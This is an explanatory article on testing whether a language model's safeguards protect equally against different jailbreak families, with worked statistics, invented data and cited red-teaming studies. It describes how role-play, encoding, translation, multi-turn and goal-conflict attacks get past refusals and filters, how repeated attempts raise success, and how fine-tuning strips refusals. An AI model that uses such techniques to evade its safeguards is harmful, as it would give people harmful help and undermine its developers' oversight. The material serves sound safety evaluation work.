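# Testing whether a model's safeguards protect equally across categories of adversarial input

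## Why protection may be unequal, and what a test of it involves

A large language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. This ability also lets it answer questions, write computer code and explain how things work, and some of those explanations could help a person do harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some users look for wordings that get past the safeguards, commonly known as jailbreaks. Companies, researchers and government institutes now test safeguards by trying many jailbreaks, and they often report a single figure, the share that worked. That figure can be low even if the model fails badly against one kind of jailbreak, as long as it resists most other kinds.

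### Safeguards, requests and attacks

The most common safeguard is refusal training. A developer takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further (fine-tunes it) on a much smaller set of examples in which the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

Filters are separate from the model. An input filter reads the user's message and can block it before the model answers. An output filter reads the answer and can stop it before the user sees it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with both, in which the input filter also catches messages written to evade the output filter. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds a filter that reads the answer together with the conversation, because a disguised answer may seem harmless on its own.

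A tester starts with base requests, which are harmful requests in plain form, with no attack technique applied. As a harmless example, suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a new detective novel and trains it not to reveal the murderer. The base request is "Who is the murderer?", and the chatbot declines to answer. One reader then asks it to play the retired detective telling an old friend how the case ended. Another asks the original question in a language the publisher never tried. Both readers want the murderer's name, but the first changes the situation around the question, while the second changes only its written form.

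Each of these belongs to an attack family, a group of techniques for disguising or reframing a base request that are thought to work in a similar way. The family is separate from the subject of the request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test suite from an industry consortium, call the kind of harm a "hazard" and the mechanism an "attack", and note that a tester can combine any attack with any hazard.

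A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. This can be hard to decide because a model may open with a refusal and then help anyway, or agree and then say nothing useful. For most hazards, Maple and colleagues count a response as a violation if it gives actionable help or treats the harmful act as acceptable. A stricter or looser rule would give different totals from the same transcripts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If the tester tries each base request several times and wants one verdict per request, the number of successes is divided by the number of base requests instead.

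### Two causes proposed in 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the best-known account of why safeguards fail unevenly. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests, trying around 30 jailbreak techniques on each. They labelled the responses by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. They proposed two causes.

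They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which a refusal would disobey an otherwise innocent instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text. In one experiment, GPT-4 gave harmful help on 25% of the requests when the prompt included instructions that made a refusal awkward to phrase. When the researchers reversed those instructions and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, the figure fell to zero.

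The other cause is mismatched generalisation. General training covers far more languages, formats and codes than refusal training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues wrote harmful requests in a standard text encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful help on 34% of them. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable than the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave harmful help on 3%, mostly because it could not read the encoding. In 91% of cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo neither refused nor answered.

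Both causes suggest that protection will be unequal. Attack families differ in how strongly they set instructions against refusal, and in how much they make a request differ from the refusal training data. Developers also train against the attacks they know about. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and their results are consistent with this. Three role-play prompts from a public website worked on 75%, 53% and 50% of the requests with GPT-4, but on 0%, 0% and 9% with Claude v1.3. Other techniques still worked on Claude, one on 84% of the requests.

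The researchers could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because the companies did not publish their training data. A success rate on 32 requests is also a rough measure, and the models are long out of date. Later work still draws on the two causes, however. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) studies mismatched generalisation using combined attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques that fail alone may succeed together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives uncommon languages as an example of where safeguards can fail to carry over.

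At least some AI systems now take more effort to break. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the later one's. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that two of four frontier models withstood attack under identical test conditions, while the other two were broken for under $300 each. These results compare whole systems and do not show which attack families succeeded.

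Protection also varies with the subject of the request. AISI points out that some filters cover only one kind of misuse, with the rest left to refusal training. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the FAR.AI site, said one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. A tester who tries role play mostly on biology and foreign languages mostly on fraud would confuse differences between attack families with differences between subjects, so the same base requests should be used with every family.

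### What an average hides

Suppose a tester makes the same number of attempts with each of five attack families. Four succeed 5% of the time and one succeeds 60% of the time, so the average is (4 × 5 + 60) / 5 = 16%. But an attacker who knows which family is weak, or finds out by trying all five, can succeed 60% of the time. If the tester then adds five more families that also succeed 5% of the time, the average drops to 10.5%, even though the model hasn't changed and the weak family still works 60% of the time.

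The average shows how often attacks would succeed if attackers chose attack families in the same proportions as the tester did. That may be a fair estimate of careless misuse, but it is a poor guide to a determined attacker, who would choose the families most likely to succeed.

Choice goes further than picking the best family once. Different techniques may work on different requests, so an attacker who can switch will reach more of them. Over the same base requests, three quantities always stand in this order:

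average ASR ≤ ASR of the weakest-protected family ≤ share of requests on which at least one family succeeds

The Claude v1.3 results show how much these measures can differ. The 28 success rates that Wei and colleagues list average about 17%, the best single technique reached 84%, and an attacker free to use any of the 28 succeeded on every request. Several of the 28 were deliberately weakened versions that served as controls and lowered the average, so the average depends heavily on which techniques the tester includes. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar gap within two attack families, where the best single setting missed requests that other settings of the same attack reached.

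A recent benchmark shows the same pattern in milder form. Maple and colleagues ran eleven attacks on eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and report an overall success rate of 18.65%. Role-play and template attacks reached 35.7%, nearly twice that, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format reached 32.8%. Four other categories ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. The low rate for encoded requests may not reflect protection, since a model that cannot decode a request cannot help with it, regardless of its safeguards.

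The judge's errors are another source of doubt. When checked against human labels, it passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as harmful. If that second error rate held throughout the benchmark, a model that gave only safe responses would have an ASR of about 38%, higher than any of the category figures above. The judge's false alarm rate must therefore have been lower on the benchmark than on the labelled sample, but we can't tell from these figures whether it was equally low in every category. This matters because, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes, a judge whose errors vary by attack method can change which attack looks strongest. The gap between 35.7% and 12.0% is good reason to suspect unequal protection, but its exact size is uncertain.

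### Two meanings of "fine-tuning protection"

"Fine-tuning protection" can mean the protection that fine-tuning produces, through the refusal training described above, or protection that has to survive fine-tuning by somebody else. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and some companies let customers fine-tune models that the company hosts. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) covers both senses. It describes how developers train models to refuse, how a few harmful examples can erode those refusals, and how newer methods try to make them last. *TamperBench* (2026) measures how well refusal lasts in 21 open-weight models.

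The two senses of protection need different tests. To test protection that fine-tuning produces, the tester keeps the weights fixed and varies the prompt. To test protection that must survive fine-tuning, the tester changes the weights and then checks whether the model still refuses. A good result on one test is only weak evidence of a good result on the other. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals trained into open-weight models, no matter how well those refusals held up against clever prompts.

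### Telling a real difference from chance

Two attack families will almost never produce exactly the same success rate, even if the safeguard protects equally against both, so a tester needs a way to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one attack method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%. The first method did better in the test, but the inference that it would also do better on other requests of the same kind needs support.

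The inference usually starts from a null hypothesis of no difference, which here means that both methods have the same success rate over all the requests the tester cares about. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Chouldechova and colleagues don't report the number of attempts, and the p-value depends on it. With 20 attempts per method, a standard approximate test gives a p-value of about 0.11, so luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. With 100 attempts per method, the p-value is about 0.0004, which makes luck an implausible explanation.

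A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of values that fit the data. Testers compute a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. In the imaginary case, the interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +55 percentage points with 20 attempts per method, and from about 12 to 38 with 100. A p-value of 0.11 does not show that two families are equal when the data also fit a gap of 50 points. To support a claim of equality, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

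Published work on safeguards uses such intervals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) reports that attacks on an undefended model succeeded at a rate of 0.74 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.79). Under one class of attack, five of the seven safeguards it tested left the rate inside that interval, so there is little evidence that they helped. A separate guard model reduced the rate to 0.03.

All of these calculations assume that attempts are statistically independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Attack data can easily violate this assumption. Suppose the 100 attempts per method were 20 base requests tried five times each, and every request gave the same result all five times. The tester would then have only 20 independent observations per method, and the correct p-value would be 0.11 instead of 0.0004. Real repeats agree less consistently, so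 the correct p-value usually lies between the two. Better statistics will not fix every problem. Chouldechova and colleagues worry less about chance than about bias, such as a judge that makes more mistakes on one method's responses than on the other's.

### The order of the work

The tester first writes down a definition of "equal", because equal success rates and equal improvement over an undefended model can give opposite answers. The tester then chooses the attack families and sets rules for sorting techniques into them that do not depend on the results. Next, the tester puts the same base requests through every family, with the same number of tries, on the safeguarded model and an undefended one, and checks the judge against human labels separately for each family. After that, the tester runs a statistical test that accounts for repeated use of the same requests. If the families differ,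 the tester has to find out whether the safeguard is weak against one of them or whether hard prompts or a weak model produced the gap. If the developer discloses which attacks were used in training, the tester can also check whether protection falls as attacks become less similar to those. If outsiders can fine-tune the model, the tester repeats the measurement after further fine-tuning. Finally, the tester writes a conclusion that claims no more than the families, requests and models in the test can support.

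## Deciding what "equal" means before measuring

A tester who says a safeguard protects equally against two attack families could mean that attacks from both succeed equally often, or that the safeguard stops the same share of the attacks from each family that would otherwise have worked. An invented data set will show how much the two claims can differ.

### Four measures of one test

Suppose a tester writes each of 200 base requests in four disguised forms: role-play, translation, encoding and multi-turn (spread over several messages). The tester tries each of the resulting 800 prompts once on the safeguarded model and once on an undefended comparator, which is the same or a closely matched model without the safeguard, for a total of 1,600 attempts. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

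| Attack family | Successes, undefended | Successes, safeguarded | Residual ASR | Risk difference | Relative protection | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 160 | 8 | 4% | 76 points | 95% | 0.010 |
| Translation | 80 | 8 | 4% | 36 points | 90% | 0.063 |
| Encoding | 40 | 10 | 5% | 15 points | 75% | 0.21 |
| Multi-turn | 140 | 28 | 14% | 56 points | 80% | 0.070 |

If u is the attack success rate on the undefended model and s is the rate on the safeguarded one, the four measures are:

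- residual ASR = s
- risk difference = u − s
- relative protection = 1 − s/u
- odds ratio = [s/(1 − s)] / [u/(1 − u)]

For role-play, u is 160/200, or 80%, and s is 8/200, or 4%. The risk difference is 76 percentage points, and relative protection is 1 − 4/80, or 95%. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the undefended odds are 160/40, or 4, and the safeguarded odds are 8/192, or about 0.042. Dividing the safeguarded odds by the undefended odds gives an odds ratio of about 0.010. A lower odds ratio means stronger protection.

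Multi-turn attacks are worst on residual ASR, but encoding is worst on the other three measures. The measures disagree because the families start from different undefended rates. Suppose the safeguard stopped 90% of the otherwise successful attacks in every family. Role-play would fall from 80% to 8%, a drop of 72 points, and encoding would fall from 20% to 2%, a drop of 18. The two families would have equal relative protection but different risk differences. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the general rule for medicine: if a treatment and a patient characteristic both affect the outcome, the treatment's effect must vary with that characteristic on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both.

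*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with data on drugs for high blood pressure. Without treatment, about 20% of one group of patients and 1.5% of another had a stroke within five years. The drugs cut that risk by 40% in both groups, which prevented about 8 strokes per 100 patients in the first group but only 0.6 per 100 in the second. A patient at low risk might reasonably decline the drug, even though it reduces their risk by the same proportion.

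### Which measure suits which decision

Residual ASR matters most to someone deciding whether to release a model, because attackers will face the safeguarded version. Multi-turn attacks would then need attention first, and the poor protection against encoding would matter less for now, since few encoded requests succeed anyway.

The risk difference is the number of successful attacks the safeguard prevents per 100 attempts. A developer can weigh that number against the safeguard's drawbacks, such as refusals of harmless requests. The mean of the four risk differences, 45.75 points, also equals the drop in the overall rate from 52.5% to 6.75%. But the risk difference is a poor measure of equality because its maximum differs between families. Even a perfect safeguard could lower the success rate of encoding attacks by only 20 points, while this one lowers the rate for multi-turn attacks by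 56.

Relative protection best matches the question of whether a safeguard works equally well everywhere. Colnet and colleagues argue that a ratio of risks is a natural measure when a treatment only prevents events. Suppose a safeguard stops a fixed share f of the attacks that would have worked and never helps another attack succeed. The attack success rate with the safeguard is then s = u(1 − f), where u is the undefended rate, and relative protection equals f whatever u is. The assumption that the safeguard never helps an attack seems safe for a filter that can only block, but refusal training changes the model itself, so it could in principle make some attacks more effective.

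Relative protection can also reveal a weakness that residual ASR does not. A quarter of the encoded requests that work on the undefended model still work on the safeguarded one. If a more capable successor could decode more of these requests, its undefended rate might rise from 20% to 80%. If relative protection stayed at 75%, residual ASR would then rise from 5% to 20%. By comparison, role-play already has an undefended rate of 80%, but its residual ASR is only 4%.

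Relative protection is also undefined if no attack works on the undefended model, and unstable if only a few do. With four undefended successes and two safeguarded ones, it is 50%, but one more or one fewer safeguarded success would move it to 25% or 75%. Pooling all four families also makes protection look slightly better, at 87% compared with a plain average of 85%, because pooling weights each family by its undefended successes, and encoding accounts for only 40 of the 420.

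The answer also depends on whether the tester counts successful attacks or failed ones. The share of attacks that fail rises from 60% to 96% for translation, a factor of 1.6, and from 30% to 86% for multi-turn, a factor of 2.9. Multi-turn now seems better protected than translation, the reverse of the ranking by relative protection. The odds ratio avoids this problem because swapping successes and failures only inverts it. It is also the natural scale for logistic regression, a common statistical model for yes/no outcomes. However, it is easy to misread. For role-play, one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked still gets through, but the odds ratio of 0.010 may suggest one in a hundred. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when successes are rare on both models.

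For a test of equal protection, relative protection is the best main measure, with residual ASR reported beside it to show how often attacks still succeed. The tester should commit to this choice before collecting data. *Estimation of a Common Effect Parameter from Follow-Up Data* warns that two researchers who use different scales can draw conflicting conclusions from the same data. A tester who chooses afterwards can therefore pick a scale that makes two categories look equally protected. For example, role-play and translation look identical on residual ASR, and translation and multi-turn look nearly identical on the odds ratio.

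### Finding an undefended comparator

A filter is the easy case because the tester can switch it off without changing anything else. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated search for working attacks against a bare model and against that model behind each of seven safeguards. The search adapted to each safeguard, so the comparison held the method and budget constant but not the prompts. The invented data set instead uses the same fixed prompts for both models. Fixed prompts test a safeguard against known attacks but not, as an adaptive search does, against an attacker who responds to failure. Mixing the two designs would be a mistake, since a family tested with fixed prompts could seem better protected only because its attacker never adapted.

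One of their results shows how much a comparator adds. The guard model cut the success rate of one attack family from 74% to 3%, a relative protection of 96%. Under another family, 19% of attacks got past it. The undefended rate can't exceed 100%, so relative protection against that family was at most 81%. The second family had only a thirtieth of the search budget, which should have made it weaker, so the budget doesn't explain the gap. These are single estimates for one old model. Two runs of the same attack on the bare model also agreed only moderately on which requests succeeded (a correlation of 0.62), so one pass over a comparator is only a rough guide to which individual requests are vulnerable.

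Refusal training can't be switched off, so measuring its effect requires a second model for comparison. The best choice is a "helpful-only" version of the same model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Outsiders can rarely get one. The model before any fine-tuning is a poorer match because it may fail to follow the request at all, and its low success rate would then make the safeguard look less useful than it is. A third option is a copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of making such copies. It finds that neither consistently removes more refusals, and that refusing less does not by itself mean a model can give harmful help.

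When none of these is available, harmless questions with known answers can stand in for part of the comparison. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) describes experiments on a model trained to refuse questions from ordinary tests, including school mathematics, so that researchers could check whether its answers under attack were correct. Some attacks barely reduced its accuracy, while others reduced it by up to 91%. There was no clear link between how often an attack got past the refusal and how much it reduced accuracy.

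*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) applied the same idea to five Claude models, using 28 attacks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Much of the weaker models' loss came from failing to decode the question, and the stronger models' success at decoding it makes the hypothetical rise from 20% to 80% more plausible. These experiments measure how much ability a model keeps under attack, but not how often it would give harmful help without safeguards, so they cannot supply the undefended ASR.

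In the invented data, the safeguard's protection differs among role-play, translation and encoding attacks: it stops 95% of otherwise successful attacks in one of these families and 75% in another. A tester with no comparator would have only the residual rates of 4%, 4%, 5% and 14%, and would probably conclude that the safeguard protects about equally against those three families.

Counting blocked attempts does not show how much protection a safeguard adds. *BASIS* (2026) covers filters against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model has to process. Filters that reject every injection they detect also reject many that the model would have ignored. In the invented data set, 160 of the 200 encoded requests fail without any safeguard. In the extreme case, a filter that blocked exactly those 160 would have a block rate of 80% and a relative protection of zero.

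### What a success rate is an estimate of

The 4% for role-play describes 200 particular attempts, but the tester wants to know about attempts that nobody has made yet. Chouldechova and colleagues use the statistical terms "estimate" for the test result and "estimand" for the quantity it is meant to approximate. Here the estimand is the chance that a role-play attack would succeed on a request drawn at random from all the requests that matter to the tester.

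To define an estimand, they propose a probabilistic threat model with three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful help, as an ideal expert would judge them. The goal distribution gives the base requests attackers might make and the probability of each. The conditions cover the attacker's method, information and resources. In practice, the judge stands in for the ideal expert, and a finite list of requests stands in for the goal distribution. The tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one request into a single verdict.

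Two success rates can be meaningfully compared only if their estimands, the quantities they are meant to estimate, are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence. They liken violating it to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. More patients would make both figures more precise but would not make the comparison fairer. The estimates must also be accurate.

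The invented test uses the same 200 requests and success criteria for every attack family, so the goal distribution does not change with the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing rates across subjects to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. They make an exception when the requests reflect what users of a deployed system actually send. The rates can then show which subject's harmful requests the system complies with more often in practice, but not that it is inherently weaker on that subject.

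Keeping the conditions equal is harder. A multi-turn attempt takes several messages and a translation attempt takes one, so allowing one attempt per request does not equalize effort. The tester has to decide whether to hold attempts, messages or cost constant, and report that choice. Which comparison is fair may depend on whether the attacker is limited by time or money.

### One attempt or many

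Chouldechova and colleagues found a failure of coherence in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack method and 0.31 for an established method on the same model. The new method collected 392 responses to each request, 8 under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The established method produced one response per request. The 0.89 was therefore approximately the share of requests for which at least one of 392 attempts worked, while the 0.31 was the share for which a single attempt worked.

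A short calculation shows how much the extra attempts can matter. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

probability of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at just 1% and K at 392, this comes to 98%. The comparison between 0.89 and 0.31 is therefore not good evidence that the new method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests, with no attack technique, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, although the two studies used different judges.

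The formula applies to one request at a time, and the chance of success varies between requests. To get the best-of-K rate for a whole family, the tester has to calculate 1 − (1 − p)^K for each request and then average the results. Two families with the same one-shot rate can therefore have very different best-of-K rates. In the invented data, role-play and translation each succeed on 8 of the 200 requests. If every role-play request has a 4% chance of success on each attempt, the expected rate after 50 attempts per request is 1 − 0.96^50, or 87%. If translation always works on the same 8 requests and never on the other 192, its rate after 50 attempts is still 4%.

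For a given one-shot rate, evenly spread success gives the highest possible best-of-K rate, and fully concentrated success gives the lowest. A single pass over the requests can't distinguish the two patterns, but a second pass gives strong evidence of which one holds. If success is concentrated, the same 8 requests succeed again, whereas if it is evenly spread, the expected number that succeed both times is 200 × 0.04 × 0.04, or about 0.3.

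Vaccine researchers are familiar with this distinction. Edlefsen (2014), in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*, contrasts "leaky" vaccines, which lower everyone's risk at each exposure, with "all-or-none" vaccines, which protect some people completely and others not at all. A leaky vaccine that halves the risk protects about half of the people who have one exposure that would otherwise infect them, but only about 0.2% of those who have nine. One common measure of vaccine efficacy is one minus the infection rate in the vaccinated group divided by the rate in the unvaccinated group, which is the same formula as relative protection.

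Relative protection can therefore fall sharply with repeated attempts. If role-play's successes are spread evenly across requests on both models, then after 50 attempts it succeeds on practically 100% of requests on the undefended model and 87% on the safeguarded one, so relative protection falls from 95% to 13%. If translation works only on a fixed set of requests on each model, relative protection against it stays at 90%. A tester who made one attempt per request would conclude that the safeguards protect better against role-play than against translation, but would conclude the opposite after 50.

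Real attacks lie between the extremes, but their rankings can still change with the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested several attack methods on 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly altered the text did worse on the first attempt than one that used a specially trained attack model. By 15 attempts it was doing better, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other method.

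Feng and colleagues also tried to predict such results from fewer attempts. They assumed that each request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. If α is 0.5, for example, four times as many attempts halve that share. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^K gave an average error of 12 points, largely because the formula gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding.

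Later work casts doubt on how well such predictions apply to other attacks. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an attack for which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, others rarely, and many never in 100 attempts. A single beta curve could not describe that pattern. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. A tester who needs to know what happens over 1,000 attempts should make that many on at least some of the requests.

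K should reflect the attacker in the threat model. A service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests limits the number of attempts, at least for people who can't easily open new accounts. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can try as often as their computing budget allows.

If the families have already had different numbers of attempts, the tester can often still bring them to a common K. Feng and colleagues describe a formula from research on code-writing models for this purpose. If c of n attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of K of them includes at least one success is

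1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With one success in ten attempts and K = 5, the result is 50%. The tester averages this figure over all the requests in a family. The formula works only for K up to n, and only if the tester has kept the result of every attempt instead of just the best one.

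## Drawing the categories

The invented data set sorts attacks into role-play, translation, encoding and multi-turn. Another tester might treat translation and encoding as one family, since both change the written form of a request. The merged family would have 120 successes in 400 attempts on the undefended model and 18 in 400 on the safeguarded one, which gives a relative protection of 85%. Merging would hide the weakness against encoding, where relative protection is only 75%, because comparing categories doesn't reveal differences within them.

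### Ways to sort attacks

One option is to sort attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, a study since renamed *JailbreakRadar*, sorted 17 published methods by whether they change the original question and, if so, how they produce the new wording. This gave six categories:

- Human-based methods use prompts that people have shared online.
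- Obfuscation-based methods encode, translate or break up the question.
- Heuristic-based methods start from a known jailbreak and vary it by random or evolutionary search.
- Feedback-based methods revise a prompt in response to scores or to signals from inside the model.
- Fine-tuning-based methods train a separate model to write attacks.
- Parameter-based methods keep the question as it is and change the settings that control how the model generates text.

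These categories are useful for studying how much effort an attack takes and how easily it can be detected. Chu and colleagues found that heuristic-based attacks usually worked well on models without added defences, but that even lightweight filters stopped them completely. These attacks are developed from existing jailbreak prompts, so they tend to look alike. The categories are less useful for explaining why a prompt works, because a feedback-based search may produce either a role-play prompt or an appeal to authority.

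*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into seven families by how they persuade the model or disguise the request. Two of the families are impersonation and persuasion. A third, privilege escalation, claims that the user or the model has special permission. Cognitive overload buries the request in a long or complicated task, and encoding and obfuscation change its written form. Goal conflict gives the model another instruction that conflicts with refusing. Data poisoning usually means tampering with training data, but here it means filling the conversation with false premises or escalating it step by step.

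The researchers asked 48 master's students to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 9.4% for encoding to 17.2% for data poisoning, compared with 6.4% when students asked directly. Sorting attacks by mechanism lets a tester check the two causes Wei and colleagues proposed. Giarrusso and colleagues link goal conflict to competing objectives and encoding to mismatched generalisation, so a difference in success rates between those families would suggest which cause matters more for a given safeguard.

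Attacks can also be sorted by the defence they target. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, divided defences into four checkpoints, according to whether they check the input or the output and whether they check for literal wording or intent. They designed 13 techniques to get past these checkpoints and tried them on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their score, which gives partial credit when a response leaks some harmful information, was 13% for techniques aimed at literal input checks and between 72% and 79% for those aimed at the two output checks.

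Developers who use these figures to choose which defence to repair are relying on an assumption about how the model works. A request reaches the output checks only if it has passed the input checks, and the techniques aimed at the output also reword the request, so their high scores could come from weak input checks. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju themselves call the four checkpoints an abstraction and note that refusal training affects every stage at once. A developer can settle this by logging which filter blocked each attempt, but an outsider usually can't.

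Other schemes group inputs by language, modality (text, image or sound) or number of messages. Comparing results across languages, for example, tests whether refusals learned mostly in English carry over to Zulu.

A tester can use any of these principles, but mixing them creates overlaps. In the invented data set, role-play is a kind of disguise and multi-turn describes the length of the exchange, so a role-play attack spread over six messages would fit both families. The tester could remove this overlap by limiting role-play, translation and encoding attacks to one message and keeping multi-turn attacks in plain English with no assigned role. Some techniques also differ by degree, so a later section replaces categories with a continuous measure of distance from the training data.

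### Separating technique from topic

Developers often sort results by the subject of the request instead. In the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, most misuse results concern subjects such as illegal substances, biological weapons and surveillance. The summary also distinguishes single-turn from multi-turn tests and covers prompt injection separately. The model did better than its predecessor in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

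Safeguards can also be divided by topic. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology that allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone. The MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues instead reports success rates by attack technique.

Results by topic help a developer decide which harms need attention, but they cannot show whether role-play works better than translation. If topics are unevenly spread across techniques, two equally effective techniques can appear to differ. Suppose half of the 200 invented requests concern biology and half concern fraud, and the safeguard includes a filter that covers only biology. Role-play and translation both fail on every biology request and succeed on 8% of fraud requests. The table compares the results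 when the tester uses the same requests for both families with the results when the tester writes separate requests for each, mostly about biology for role-play and mostly about fraud for translation.

| Design | Attack family | Biology | Fraud | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same requests | Role-play | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 4% |
| Same requests | Translation | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 4% |
| Uneven topics | Role-play | 0 of 150 | 4 of 50 | 2% |
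| Uneven topics | Translation | 0 of 50 | 12 of 150 | 6% |

When the mix of topics differs between the two categories, translation seems three times as successful as role-play, with a p-value of about 0.04 on a standard test, but the difference comes entirely from the topics. Comparing against an undefended model doesn't remove this distortion. If, on the undefended model, role-play succeeds on 80% of requests about either topic and translation on 40%, relative protection comes out at 97.5% for role-play and 85% for translation, when the correct figures are 95% and 90%.

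Comparing within topics solves the problem, because both families succeed on 8% of fraud requests in either design. The tester can also average the two topic rates with equal weight, which returns both families to 4%. Using the same requests for every family is simpler, and Chu and colleagues did so with 160 questions, ten on each of 16 topics.

In the study by Giarrusso and colleagues, students chose their own techniques for nine tasks. One task, which involved getting around arbitrary restrictions, had a success rate of 48%, and the researchers say it skewed the overall results. Any technique that students favoured on that task would look stronger than it was. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju applied their techniques to a common set of harm topics, but some of the techniques use different wording for violent topics than for others, so differences in results between those topics may partly reflect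 differences in technique.

### Rules for labelling attacks

If the tester builds every prompt from a template, the template determines the prompt's category. Attacks collected from volunteers or the internet need labels, and the tester should define the categories before seeing any results. Each definition should include examples and say how to label borderline cases. Two people should then label the attacks independently, without seeing the model's responses, since knowing that an attack worked could affect which category they choose.

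The tester should report how often the two people agreed, and how much of that agreement could be luck. Suppose they sort 100 attacks into role-play and persuasion, each calls 80 of them role-play, and they agree on 80 of the 100. People who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

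kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38, which is low. The two people agreed on only 10 of the 30 attacks that at least one of them labeled persuasion. A success rate for persuasion would depend heavily on whose labels the tester used.

Giarrusso and colleagues labelled their conversations by hand but report no measure of agreement. They also tried GPT-5 as a labeller on 91 successful conversations, asking it to name the techniques likely to make the model comply. GPT-5 recovered an average of 26% of the human family labels with the taxonomy in its instructions and 22% without it. Newer models may do better, and some of the mismatch could come from inconsistent human labels. Even so, these results are a good reason to check an automatic labeller against people before relying on it.

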